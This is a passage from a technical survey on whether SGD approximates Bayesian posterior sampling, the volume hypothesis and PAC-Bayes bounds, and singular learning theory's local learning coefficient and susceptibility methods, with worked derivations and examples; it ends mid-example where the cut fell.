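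A more basic problem is that the chains stay close to where they start. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* stresses that even HMC, with its long paths, explores a basin efficiently but has trouble crossing barriers between basins. In neural networks, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that two or three HMC chains were only slightly better than one for the same total computation, and concluded that barriers in the posterior hardly obstruct HMC. But their chains took tens of thousands of full-gradient steps per sample, and a short run with batch gradients has far less opportunity to leave its basin.

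If a chain never leaves its basin, the method has the same flaw as deep ensembles, which weight each region by the share of random starts that lead there. Short chains describe a region's shape well but don't change its weight. Running each chain for long enough would correct the weights, which is why Duffield and colleagues can say that parallel chains converge to the posterior. But that takes far longer than the brief runs that make the method practical.

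Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic budget, and they name exploration as one of two core problems for the field. They write that sampling "remains an approximate method" and aim for a better approximation than the rigid ones. Their claim is more modest than Neal's because it doesn't promise arbitrary accuracy, and their case for sampling depends on how well the samples predict. Short chains would still weight the regions correctly if ordinary training happened to reach each region about as often as its posterior probability requires.

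## The view that ordinary training already draws from the posterior

Two arguments, often confused, suggest that ordinary training ends up in each region of weight space with roughly its posterior probability. The noise argument is that random batches keep the weights moving around a minimum, and their spread resembles the posterior. The volume argument, which doesn't depend on noise, is that solutions that work on new data fill so much of weight space that almost any training method finds one.

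### The step size at which SGD matches the posterior

SGD with a constant step size never comes to rest, because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the distribution into which the weights settle. For a single weight the calculation is short. Let $L$ be the loss averaged over $N$ examples, including the weight penalty, and suppose it has its minimum at $w = 0$ with curvature $A$, so that $L(w) = \frac{1}{2}Aw^2$. A batch of $S$ examples gives the gradient $Aw + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random with variance $C/S$ and $C$ is the variance of one example's gradient. A step of size $\eta$ is then

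$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta(Aw_t + \xi_t) = (1 - \eta A)\,w_t - \eta\, \xi_t$$

The pull towards the minimum multiplies the variance $V$ of the weight by $(1-\eta A)^2$, and the noise adds $\eta^2 C/S$. These effects balance when

$$V = (1-\eta A)^2 V + \frac{\eta^2 C}{S}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\eta C}{SA(2 - \eta A)} \approx \frac{\eta C}{2SA}$$

The approximation holds for small steps. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL(w)}$, which is a Gaussian with variance $1/(NA)$. Setting the two variances equal gives the matching step size:

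$$\eta = \frac{2S}{NC}$$

With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and $A = C = 1$, the matching step size is 0.004, and SGD's distribution and the posterior both have a standard deviation of about 0.0045. At a step size of 0.1, SGD's variance is about 25 times the posterior's, so SGD samples a posterior with a temperature of about 25.

The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its variance is the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small and that the loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction. On a linear regression problem, Mandt and colleagues found a close match between the predicted and measured spread. The derivation is harder to apply to neural networks, because their loss is almost flat in many directions. In a direction with curvature $A$, it takes about $1/(\eta A)$ steps for SGD's starting point to stop mattering. That is 250 steps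 in the example, or half a pass through the data, but 500 passes for a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

With more than one weight, a single step size usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose two independent directions have noise variances of 1 and 100. The step size that minimises the KL divergence from the posterior depends on their average, 50.5, and gives the first direction 2% of its posterior variance and the second 198%. Mandt and colleagues prove that the match becomes exact if a matrix proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance replaces the step size. That matrix is as large as the full Hessian, which makes it too large to use in a large network.

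Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that real gradient noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. If the noise $C$ is proportional to the curvature $A$, the two cancel in $\eta C/(2SA)$ and SGD spreads equally far in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrow in high-curvature directions and wide in flat ones.

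### Choosing between minima

So far the argument concerns the neighbourhood of one minimum. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to the choice between minima. They approximate the posterior probability of the region around a minimum $\hat w$ with a Gaussian, as in the Laplace approximation:

$$p(\text{region} \mid D) \propto e^{-U(\hat w)} \prod_i \left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i}\right)^{1/2}$$

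Here $U$ is the summed loss plus the weight penalty, $\lambda_i$ are its curvatures and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay. The product is MacKay's Occam factor applied to a single minimum. If two minima have the same loss but one has a hundredth of the curvature in ten directions, the flatter one has $100^{10/2} = 10^{10}$ times the probability. The sharper one would be equally probable if its summed loss were lower by 23, which is only about 0.0005 per example over 50,000 examples.

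A sampler at temperature $T$ divides the loss by $T$ but does not change the ratio of widths, so at $T = 25$ the sharp minimum would need an advantage of 576. More noise therefore favours flatter minima. In the one-weight model the temperature is $\eta NC/(2S)$, which is Smith and Le's "noise scale" $\eta N/S$ multiplied by $C/2$. Too little noise should leave SGD in sharp minima, and too much should keep it from fitting the data. Smith and Le concluded that there is a best batch size, which should grow in proportion to the step size and the number of training examples.

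They tested this with a network of 800 hidden units on MNIST digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000. The experiment is good evidence that the noise scale matters, but weak evidence that SGD samples the posterior, because the noise scale that gave the best test accuracy did not have to be the one that corresponds to $T = 1$. Weight decay also considerably reduced the advantage of small batches.

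The formula for choosing between minima holds only in the limit of unlimited training time. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so a run of ordinary length may stay where it first settles, as short sampling chains do.

### A symmetry that keeps SGD off the posterior

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, raise a more basic objection. Their simplest example is a network with two weights and the output $uwx$. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ changes nothing in the output, and ReLU networks have the same symmetry at every hidden unit. Let $g$ be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $uw$. The gradient is $wg$ for $u$ and $ug$ for $w$, so one step gives

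$$(u - \eta w g)^2 - (w - \eta u g)^2 = (u^2 - w^2)(1 - \eta^2 g^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so for small steps the difference $u^2 - w^2$ can only shrink. The full gradient is zero at the minimum and would leave the difference fixed there, but batch noise keeps $g$ away from zero. If training starts at $u = 2$ and $w = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.1, and $g^2$ stays near 1, the difference falls from 3.75 to about 0.0002 in 1,000 steps. If the best product is 1, the weights end up near $u = w = 1$.

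Every pair with $uw = 1$ fits the data equally well, so the likelihood does not favour any of them. With a standard Gaussian prior, the point (2, 0.5) has about a third of the posterior density of (1, 1). SGD's long-run distribution lies entirely on the lines $u = w$ and $u = -w$, which have zero probability under the posterior, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Reducing the noise slows the collapse onto these lines but does not prevent it.

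This refutes the claim that SGD samples the posterior over weights, but not necessarily a claim about functions, because $u^2 - w^2$ doesn't affect the output. The distribution of the product $uw$ matters more, and Ziyin and colleagues show that it also departs from the posterior. They show that both weights collapse to zero if $\eta/S$, the step size divided by the batch size, exceeds the mean of $xy$ divided by the variance of $xy$. If $x$ is standard Gaussian and $y$ is $x$ plus noise of variance 1, the threshold is 1/3. An ordinary step size of 0.1 with batches of 100 gives 0.001, which is too small to cause the collapse in this example. They accept that SGD can be a good Bayesian sampler at a small step size, and that their theory covers only a minimal model.

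Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a weaker correspondence between SGD and the posterior. They drop the assumption of a quadratic minimum and model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which flat regions trap the weights. Under their assumptions, the local long-run distribution is a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. The adjustment includes a length scale that they fit to SGD's results, which makes agreement with those results easier to obtain.

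### Random weights are not random functions

The volume argument begins before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each weight setting $w$ to the function $f_w$ that the network computes with it. Many settings can give the same function. A prior over weights therefore gives each function $f$ a probability, namely the chance of obtaining it from random weights:

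$$P(f) = \int_{\{w \,:\, f_w = f\}} p(w)\, dw$$

A single unit shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Let it take two inputs, each +1 or −1, and answer "yes" if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, with all three weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs:

| Type of function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 2 | 10.8% |
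| Copy one input, or its opposite | 4 | 10.8% |
| "And", "or" and their variants | 8 | 4.4% |
| "Exactly one input is +1" and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

A uniform choice would give each function a probability of 6.25%. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a far stronger bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the most common one appeared in about 1% of samples. If the same formula holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

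The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten the list of their 128 outputs a lot. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with an upper bound from information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

$\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. With $a = 1$, ten extra bits of description lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000. The evidence that a network is biased comes from the sampling. The bound alone does not prove it, because all the probabilities could lie far below the bound.

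### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to trained networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They note that a small image network with just over 10,000 weights can classify its training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Something must keep training away from such bad solutions. Many researchers credit SGD, but Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that bad solutions occupy a tiny share of the weight settings that fit the training data.

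Such imbalances arise easily in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as wide in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume. With 10,000 weights, a minimum 1% wider in every direction has about $10^{43}$ times the volume.

The cleanest test is an algorithm that selects solutions only by how much volume they occupy in weight space. Chiang and colleagues used Guess & Check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training data, and repeats until a draw fits. With a uniform prior and a likelihood of 1 for weights that fit all the labels and 0 for the rest, this is exact posterior sampling. It is feasible only with a handful of training examples. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10 to the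 power of 360 million.

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights this way. As with deep ensembles, its chance of reaching a solution depends on the volume of starting points that lead there, which may differ from the volume of the solution. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker claim about basins, that each low-loss region receives probability in proportion to the prior volume of the neighbourhood that contains it.

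### From marginal likelihood to test error

The volume argument also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a function gives wrong answers on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs. The chance that it gets $N$ random training examples right is below $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$. For $K$ functions fixed in advance, the chance that any such bad function passes is at most $Ke^{-\epsilon N}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ gives

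$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all the training labels. This is the marginal likelihood when the likelihood is 1 for weights that fit every label and 0 otherwise. Guess & Check needs about $1/P(U)$ attempts to succeed, so $K$ is roughly $1/P(U)$, however many functions the network could express. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this as an effective hypothesis class whose size depends on probability instead of the number of weights.

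The PAC-Bayes theorem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") makes the reasoning rigorous. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}}{N-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the average error rate of functions drawn from the posterior. Take 10,000 examples with two possible labels and $\delta = 0.05$. If the labels are coin flips and the prior favours no labelling, $P(U)$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. If $P(U)$ is $e^{-1{,}400}$, the bound is 13%. That probability is still absurdly small, but what counts is its logarithm per example.

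Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(U)$ for real image data with the infinite-width Gaussian process and compared the bound with the test error of trained networks. They used 10,000 training images and merged the ten classes into two:

| Data set | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
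| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and the one for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 guarantees nothing. But they rank the data sets correctly, and they rose along with the true error when Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels. The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, so applying it to trained networks requires assuming that SGD samples the weights with zero training error almost uniformly. Valle Pérez and colleagues say this is the assumption that most needs further testing. A low marginal likelihood gives a weak bound but doesn't imply poor predictions, which is consistent with the wave example of Lotfi and colleagues.

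### What the arguments predict

If the noise argument is right, the step size and batch size should affect which solutions SGD finds, and training on the full data set, which has no batch noise, should generalise worse. Under the volume argument, the choice of optimiser should hardly matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier work in which full-batch gradient descent came within a few percentage points of SGD's test accuracy. This suggests that noise is not the main reason networks generalise, although it may account for the last few points. Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess & Check also did about as well as SGD on very small training sets, but later work disputes this.

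Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the volume argument may also explain why Adam and similar optimisers often do worse on new data than SGD. These methods rescale their steps, which partly undoes the unevenness of the parameter-function map, so simple functions lose some of their advantage.

If the volume argument holds, the odds of training producing one function rather than another that fits the data equally well would be the ratio of their probabilities under random weights. Suppose the unit with two inputs has learned to output "yes" in both cases where $x_1$ is +1. Four functions remain, and "copy $x_1$" is about 2.5 times as likely as "yes unless both inputs are −1". In a large network such ratios could be extremely large, and then a complicated behaviour would almost never appear unless the training data ruled out the simpler alternatives. Changing the architecture or the data could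 make that behaviour more likely, but changing the optimiser would have little effect.

This explains good performance only when the simple solution is the right one. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network did badly when the target function was complex. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that such Bayesian explanations presuppose that simpler models are better. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that researchers should work out which assumptions the prior contains, since nothing justifies the prior itself. Pakman and colleagues add that volume can't be the basic explanation, because whether a solution "generalises well" depends on the test data as well as the network. They treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, which researchers can measure without test data.

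## The view that the posterior's shape shows what a network has learned

The volume argument depends on how much of weight space each solution fills. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, adds a measure of how fast that volume shrinks as a closer fit is required. Daniel Murfet, Edmund Lau, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues apply this measure to individual trained networks. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the underlying hypothesis, that the posterior around a network's weights reflects its internal mechanisms, "Structural Bayesianism". Some weight changes don't affect the outputs and others cancel out when made together, and how the network computes its answers determines which changes these are. If the hypothesis is right, the posterior is informative about what a network has learned, even without averaging predictions over it.

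### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different weight settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. With $n$ examples, the posterior of such a model approaches a Gaussian whose width in each direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $d$ weights, its volume therefore shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is a complexity penalty of $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$. With 50,000 examples, this formula adds about 5.4 to the penalty for every weight, even one that has no effect on the predictions.

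Neural networks break both assumptions. In the two-weight network with output $uwx$, the loss is constant along the curve $uw = 1$. In larger networks, the weights leading into a hidden unit don't affect the output when all the weights leading out of it are zero (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If such a unit has 1,000 incoming weights, the classical penalty still adds about 5,400 for them.

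The Laplace approximation also fails here, because a Gaussian fitted to a flat direction is infinitely wide. Weight decay makes the width finite, but the Gaussian still extends in a straight line where the curve of good settings bends. If the flat directions are simple enough, one can leave them out of the parameter count and keep the classical formula. That doesn't work where several curves of good settings cross, a case Watanabe's theory also covers.

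### How fast the volume shrinks

Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss per example and $w^*$ a setting that minimises it. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the prior volume of the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Watanabe proved that for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Three losses with two weights show how they behave. For simplicity, take a flat prior and let $u$ and $v$ each range from −1 to 1:

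| Loss | Area within $\epsilon$ of the minimum | Area at $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Area at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon} - \epsilon$ | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $u^2v^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$ | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

With $u^2 + v^2$, the good settings form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This is the regular case, where $\lambda = d/2$. With $(u+v)^2$, a rise in $u$ can cancel a fall in $v$, so the good settings form a strip along a diagonal, and only its width shrinks as $\epsilon$ falls.

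When the loss is $u^2v^2$, it is zero along both axes, so the good settings form a cross. For each $u$ between $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and 1, $v$ can be as large as $\sqrt{\epsilon}/u$. Integrating over $u$ gives the logarithm, which comes from the extra volume where the arms meet. This loss occurs in the network $uwx$ when the true slope is zero. If the true slope is 1, the good settings form a smooth curve and the multiplicity is 1, so the geometry depends on the data as well as the architecture.

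A direction in which the loss rises like $u^4$ contributes 1/4 to the coefficient, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The contributions add when the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, so a loss of $u^2 + v^4$ has a coefficient of 3/4.

For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. It provides new coordinates $t_j$ in which the loss is locally a product of even powers $t_j^{2k_j}$ and the volume element is a product of powers $t_j^{h_j}$, up to smooth positive factors. Then

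$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for the minimum. The loss $u^2v^2$ already has this form with $k = 1$ and $h = 0$ for both weights, so each gives 1/2 and they tie. For $u^2 + v^2$, polar coordinates turn the loss into $r^2$ and the volume element into $r\,dr$. This gives $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and a coefficient of 1, in agreement with the disc. The calculation is feasible by hand only for small models.

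In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) restrict the volume to a neighbourhood of one minimum. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of that solution. When $m = 1$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights to that precision. A low LLC means many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

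The LLC has an advantage over curvature as a measure of flatness because it doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised. For the loss $(uw - 1)^2$, the curvature across the valley is 4 at $u = w = 1$ and 8.5 at $u = 2$, $w = 0.5$, although both points compute the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor and doesn't affect the exponent.

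### The free energy

The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. To see where the learning coefficient enters, replace the loss on the actual data with its expected value. The marginal likelihood is then an integral over levels of excess loss:

$$\int e^{-nL(w)}\, p(w)\, dw = e^{-nL(w^*)} \int_0^\infty e^{-n\epsilon}\, dV(\epsilon)$$

If $V(\epsilon) = c\,\epsilon^\lambda$, the integral on the right equals $c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\, n^{-\lambda}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Only settings with an excess loss of about $1/n$ or less contribute much, and their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

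$$F_n \approx n L(w^*) + \lambda \ln n + \text{constant}$$

In MacKay's terms, $n^{-\lambda}$ is the part of the Occam factor that depends on the amount of data. Watanabe's theorem covers the harder case of a random data set, where the average loss on the data replaces $L(w^*)$, a term $-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ appears, and the remainder stays bounded in probability.

The same coefficient describes performance on new data. Because the log marginal likelihood adds up the scores of successive predictions, $F_n$ grows with each new example by the Bayesian model average's loss on that example. The first term grows by $L(w^*)$ per example and the second by about $\lambda/n$. This suggests that the model average's expected loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by $\lambda/n$, which Watanabe proved to leading order. With a coefficient of 20 and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.002.

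### Why the posterior can switch suddenly

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of one network's weight space, and the region with the lower free energy has more of the posterior probability. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 20, while a simpler region has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 5. If the constants are equal, the free energies are:

| Examples | Complex region | Simple region | Posterior odds |
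|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 284.2 | 166.1 | about 10<sup>51</sup> to 1 for the simple region |
| 80,000 | 1,025.8 | 1,016.4 | about 11,000 to 1 for the simple region |
| 85,000 | 1,077.0 | 1,076.8 | nearly even |
| 90,000 | 1,128.2 | 1,137.0 | about 7,000 to 1 for the complex region |

The switch happens where $0.002\,n = 15 \ln n$, at about 85,000 examples. Although the difference in free energy changes smoothly, the odds depend on it exponentially, so nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other within 10,000 examples. If both regions had the same loss, the simpler one would stay more probable however much data was added.

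*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works this out for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input's weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, the tips of all six form a hexagon.

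The hexagon lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0482. It also fixes three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an offset, which raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5. The hexagon's weights are larger, so a standard Gaussian prior gives them a lower density, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two solutions are then equally probable when

$$0.02055\, n = 1.5 \ln n + 2.75$$

The formula predicts the switch at $n = 601$, and posterior samples showed it between 600 and 700 examples. Without the constant, the formula would have predicted about 445. Constants matter at realistic sample sizes, as in the wave example of Lotfi and colleagues, where a broad prior put the better model at a disadvantage.

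Neural networks often learn in jumps, with long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops. Chen and colleagues propose, in what they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that these jumps have a switch of this kind behind them. They accept that jumps and switches can each occur without the other. SGD may never cross between two regions if they are far apart or a high barrier separates them, and the switch from pentagon to hexagon did not appear in their training runs.

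A further difficulty is that the formula describes a growing data set, while a network in training usually sees the same data repeatedly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the LLC to rank competing basins and attributes the timing of moves between them to the dynamics of SGD. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but only much later, and suddenly, does well on new data. The paper explains this as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising one with similar training loss and a lower LLC. In the pentagon example the LLC rises because the loss falls, whereas in grokking the LLC falls while the loss barely changes. The theory allows both, so a sudden change in the LLC can be interpreted only alongside the loss.

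### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a large network, but sampling can estimate how it scales with $\epsilon$. If the summed loss in the posterior is divided by a temperature $T$, and the volume near the trained weights follows $\epsilon^\lambda$, then the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\epsilon/T}$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda T/n$, so multiplying the average excess loss of the draws by $n/T$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$.

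Lau and colleagues set $T = \ln n$, following a result of Watanabe's on estimating the free energy. They also add a penalty that keeps the draws near the trained weights $w^*$, so that the target distribution is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{ -\frac{n}{T} L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2 \right\}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the training data and $\gamma$ is the strength of the tether. The algorithm is:

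1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take SGLD steps of size $s$, each using the loss $L_B$ on a random batch:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{s}{2}\left[\gamma(w^* - w) - \frac{n}{T}\nabla L_B(w)\right] + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s)$$

3. Record the batch loss at each step, and discard the early values until the loss stops rising.
4. Average the remaining losses and compute

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left[\text{average loss of the draws} - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

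With a million examples, $\ln n$ is 13.8 and the multiplier is about 72,400. If the average loss of the draws is 0.0005 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimated LLC is 36.

The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the step size is too small, the chain doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size makes the chain unstable and the estimate too high. Lau and colleagues recommend computing the acceptance probability that a Metropolis test would give, without rejecting any steps, and tuning the step size until this probability averages between 0.90 and 0.95. The estimate can be negative if the chain finds weights with a lower loss than the trained network's.

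The tether has its own trade-off. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that when the loss is quadratic the estimate equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \frac{(n/T)\,\mu_a}{(n/T)\,\mu_a + \gamma}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the curvature along direction $a$. This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with the tether in the role of weight decay. The three weights that counted as about 1.5 parameters under MacKay's formula would give an estimate of 0.75. The true coefficient is 3/2, because the loss curves in all three directions, but the tether hides the weakly curved ones.

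Ji and colleagues object that, with standard settings, the sampling used to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the network's predictions. If the term that keeps samples near the trained weights is strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflect little besides that term. Ji and colleagues also argue that, near a trained network, any LLC estimate is a function of the curvature plus corrections. Showing that the LLC adds to ordinary curvature measurements therefore requires computing both.

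The estimator also lacks a complete proof. The theory concerns a small ball around the minimum, while the algorithm uses a Gaussian tether. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient for suitable $\gamma$. Their evidence is empirical, mainly a close match with the exact values known for linear networks.

### How a component responds to a change in the data

An LLC is a single number for a whole network, so it can't show which part does what. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, get more detail from the same sampling method by measuring how the posterior responds to a slight change in the mix of training data. The idea comes from physics, where researchers learn about a material's structure by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how its magnetisation responds.

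Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Baker and colleagues mainly use the rise in loss when the weights of one component vary and all the others stay at their trained values. The component might be an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between words. Now replace a small fraction $h$ of the training data with data from another source, such as computer code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi$ changes:

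$$\chi = \frac{T}{n} \left.\frac{\partial \langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0} = -\text{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

where $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is the average of $\phi$ under the altered posterior and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data.

The second equality makes the method practical. Raising $h$ changes the log posterior density at the rate $-\frac{n}{T}\Delta L$, apart from a constant that keeps the total probability at one. The average of $\phi$ therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $\phi$ with $-\frac{n}{T}\Delta L$. We can estimate this covariance using draws from the original posterior, without retraining the network or sampling again for each new source.

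Suppose three draws have $\phi$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and $\Delta L$ values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The covariance is 0.00013, so the susceptibility is −0.00013. With $n/T = 72{,}400$, moving one ten-thousandth of the training mix to code would lower the average of $\phi$ from 0.020 to about 0.019. Extra code would penalise the weight changes that damage the component, so the component would have less room to vary. The susceptibility is only the initial slope, and extending it to a shift of 1% would give a negative average, which is impossible.

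The method also works for single tokens (words or pieces of words). The susceptibility for a token that follows a given context is

$$\chi_{\text{token}} = -\text{Cov}(\phi, \ell_{\text{token}} - L)$$

where $\ell_{\text{token}}$ is the network's loss on that token. The susceptibility for a whole data source is the average over its tokens. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's mean across tokens and then interpret the sign. A negative value means that weight changes that damage the component also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses the token.

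Baker and colleagues put these values in a matrix with one row per token and one column per component, and use principal component analysis to find its main patterns. Each pattern links a group of tokens to a group of components, and in a small language model one of these groups matched a known circuit. Each component needs its own set of draws, which is the main limit on network size. Baker and colleagues also say the effect of the sampler's settings on the results is poorly understood.

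If $\phi$ is the loss on a test example and the change gives extra weight to one training example, the result is a Bayesian version of the influence function, which estimates how a training example affects a prediction. Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation. If a vector $dh$ of small changes to the data mix alters the posterior averages by $d\mu = \chi\, dh$ (ignoring a constant factor), the smallest data change that produces a desired alteration is

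$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the susceptibility matrix. In principle, someone could use this to choose training data that encourage one internal mechanism over another.

### Where the theorems stop

Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows without limit. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but lists the link to gradient descent as an open problem. Wang and Murfet likewise call it "a hypothesis rather than a theorem" that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours.

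In the two-weight network, all pairs with $uw = 1$ have the same loss and the same LLC, yet Ziyin and colleagues proved that SGD drifts towards pairs of equal size. The LLC can't predict that drift. It can still describe the loss around the point where training ends, even if SGD doesn't sample the posterior. The hypothesis that SGD does so is needed only for claims about which solution training will find, or for explaining good performance on new data by a low LLC.

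The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but during training, networks may spend the plateaus between jumps near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. The weights near a saddle with a loss no higher than the saddle's have nonzero volume, so the LLC has no standard definition there. The estimator still returns a number, but Levine lists finding the right quantity at a saddle as an open problem.

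The word "simple" also has a narrower meaning here than in the volume argument. Lau and colleagues concede a point from Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, that a preference for a low LLC would not by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. They give an example with one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

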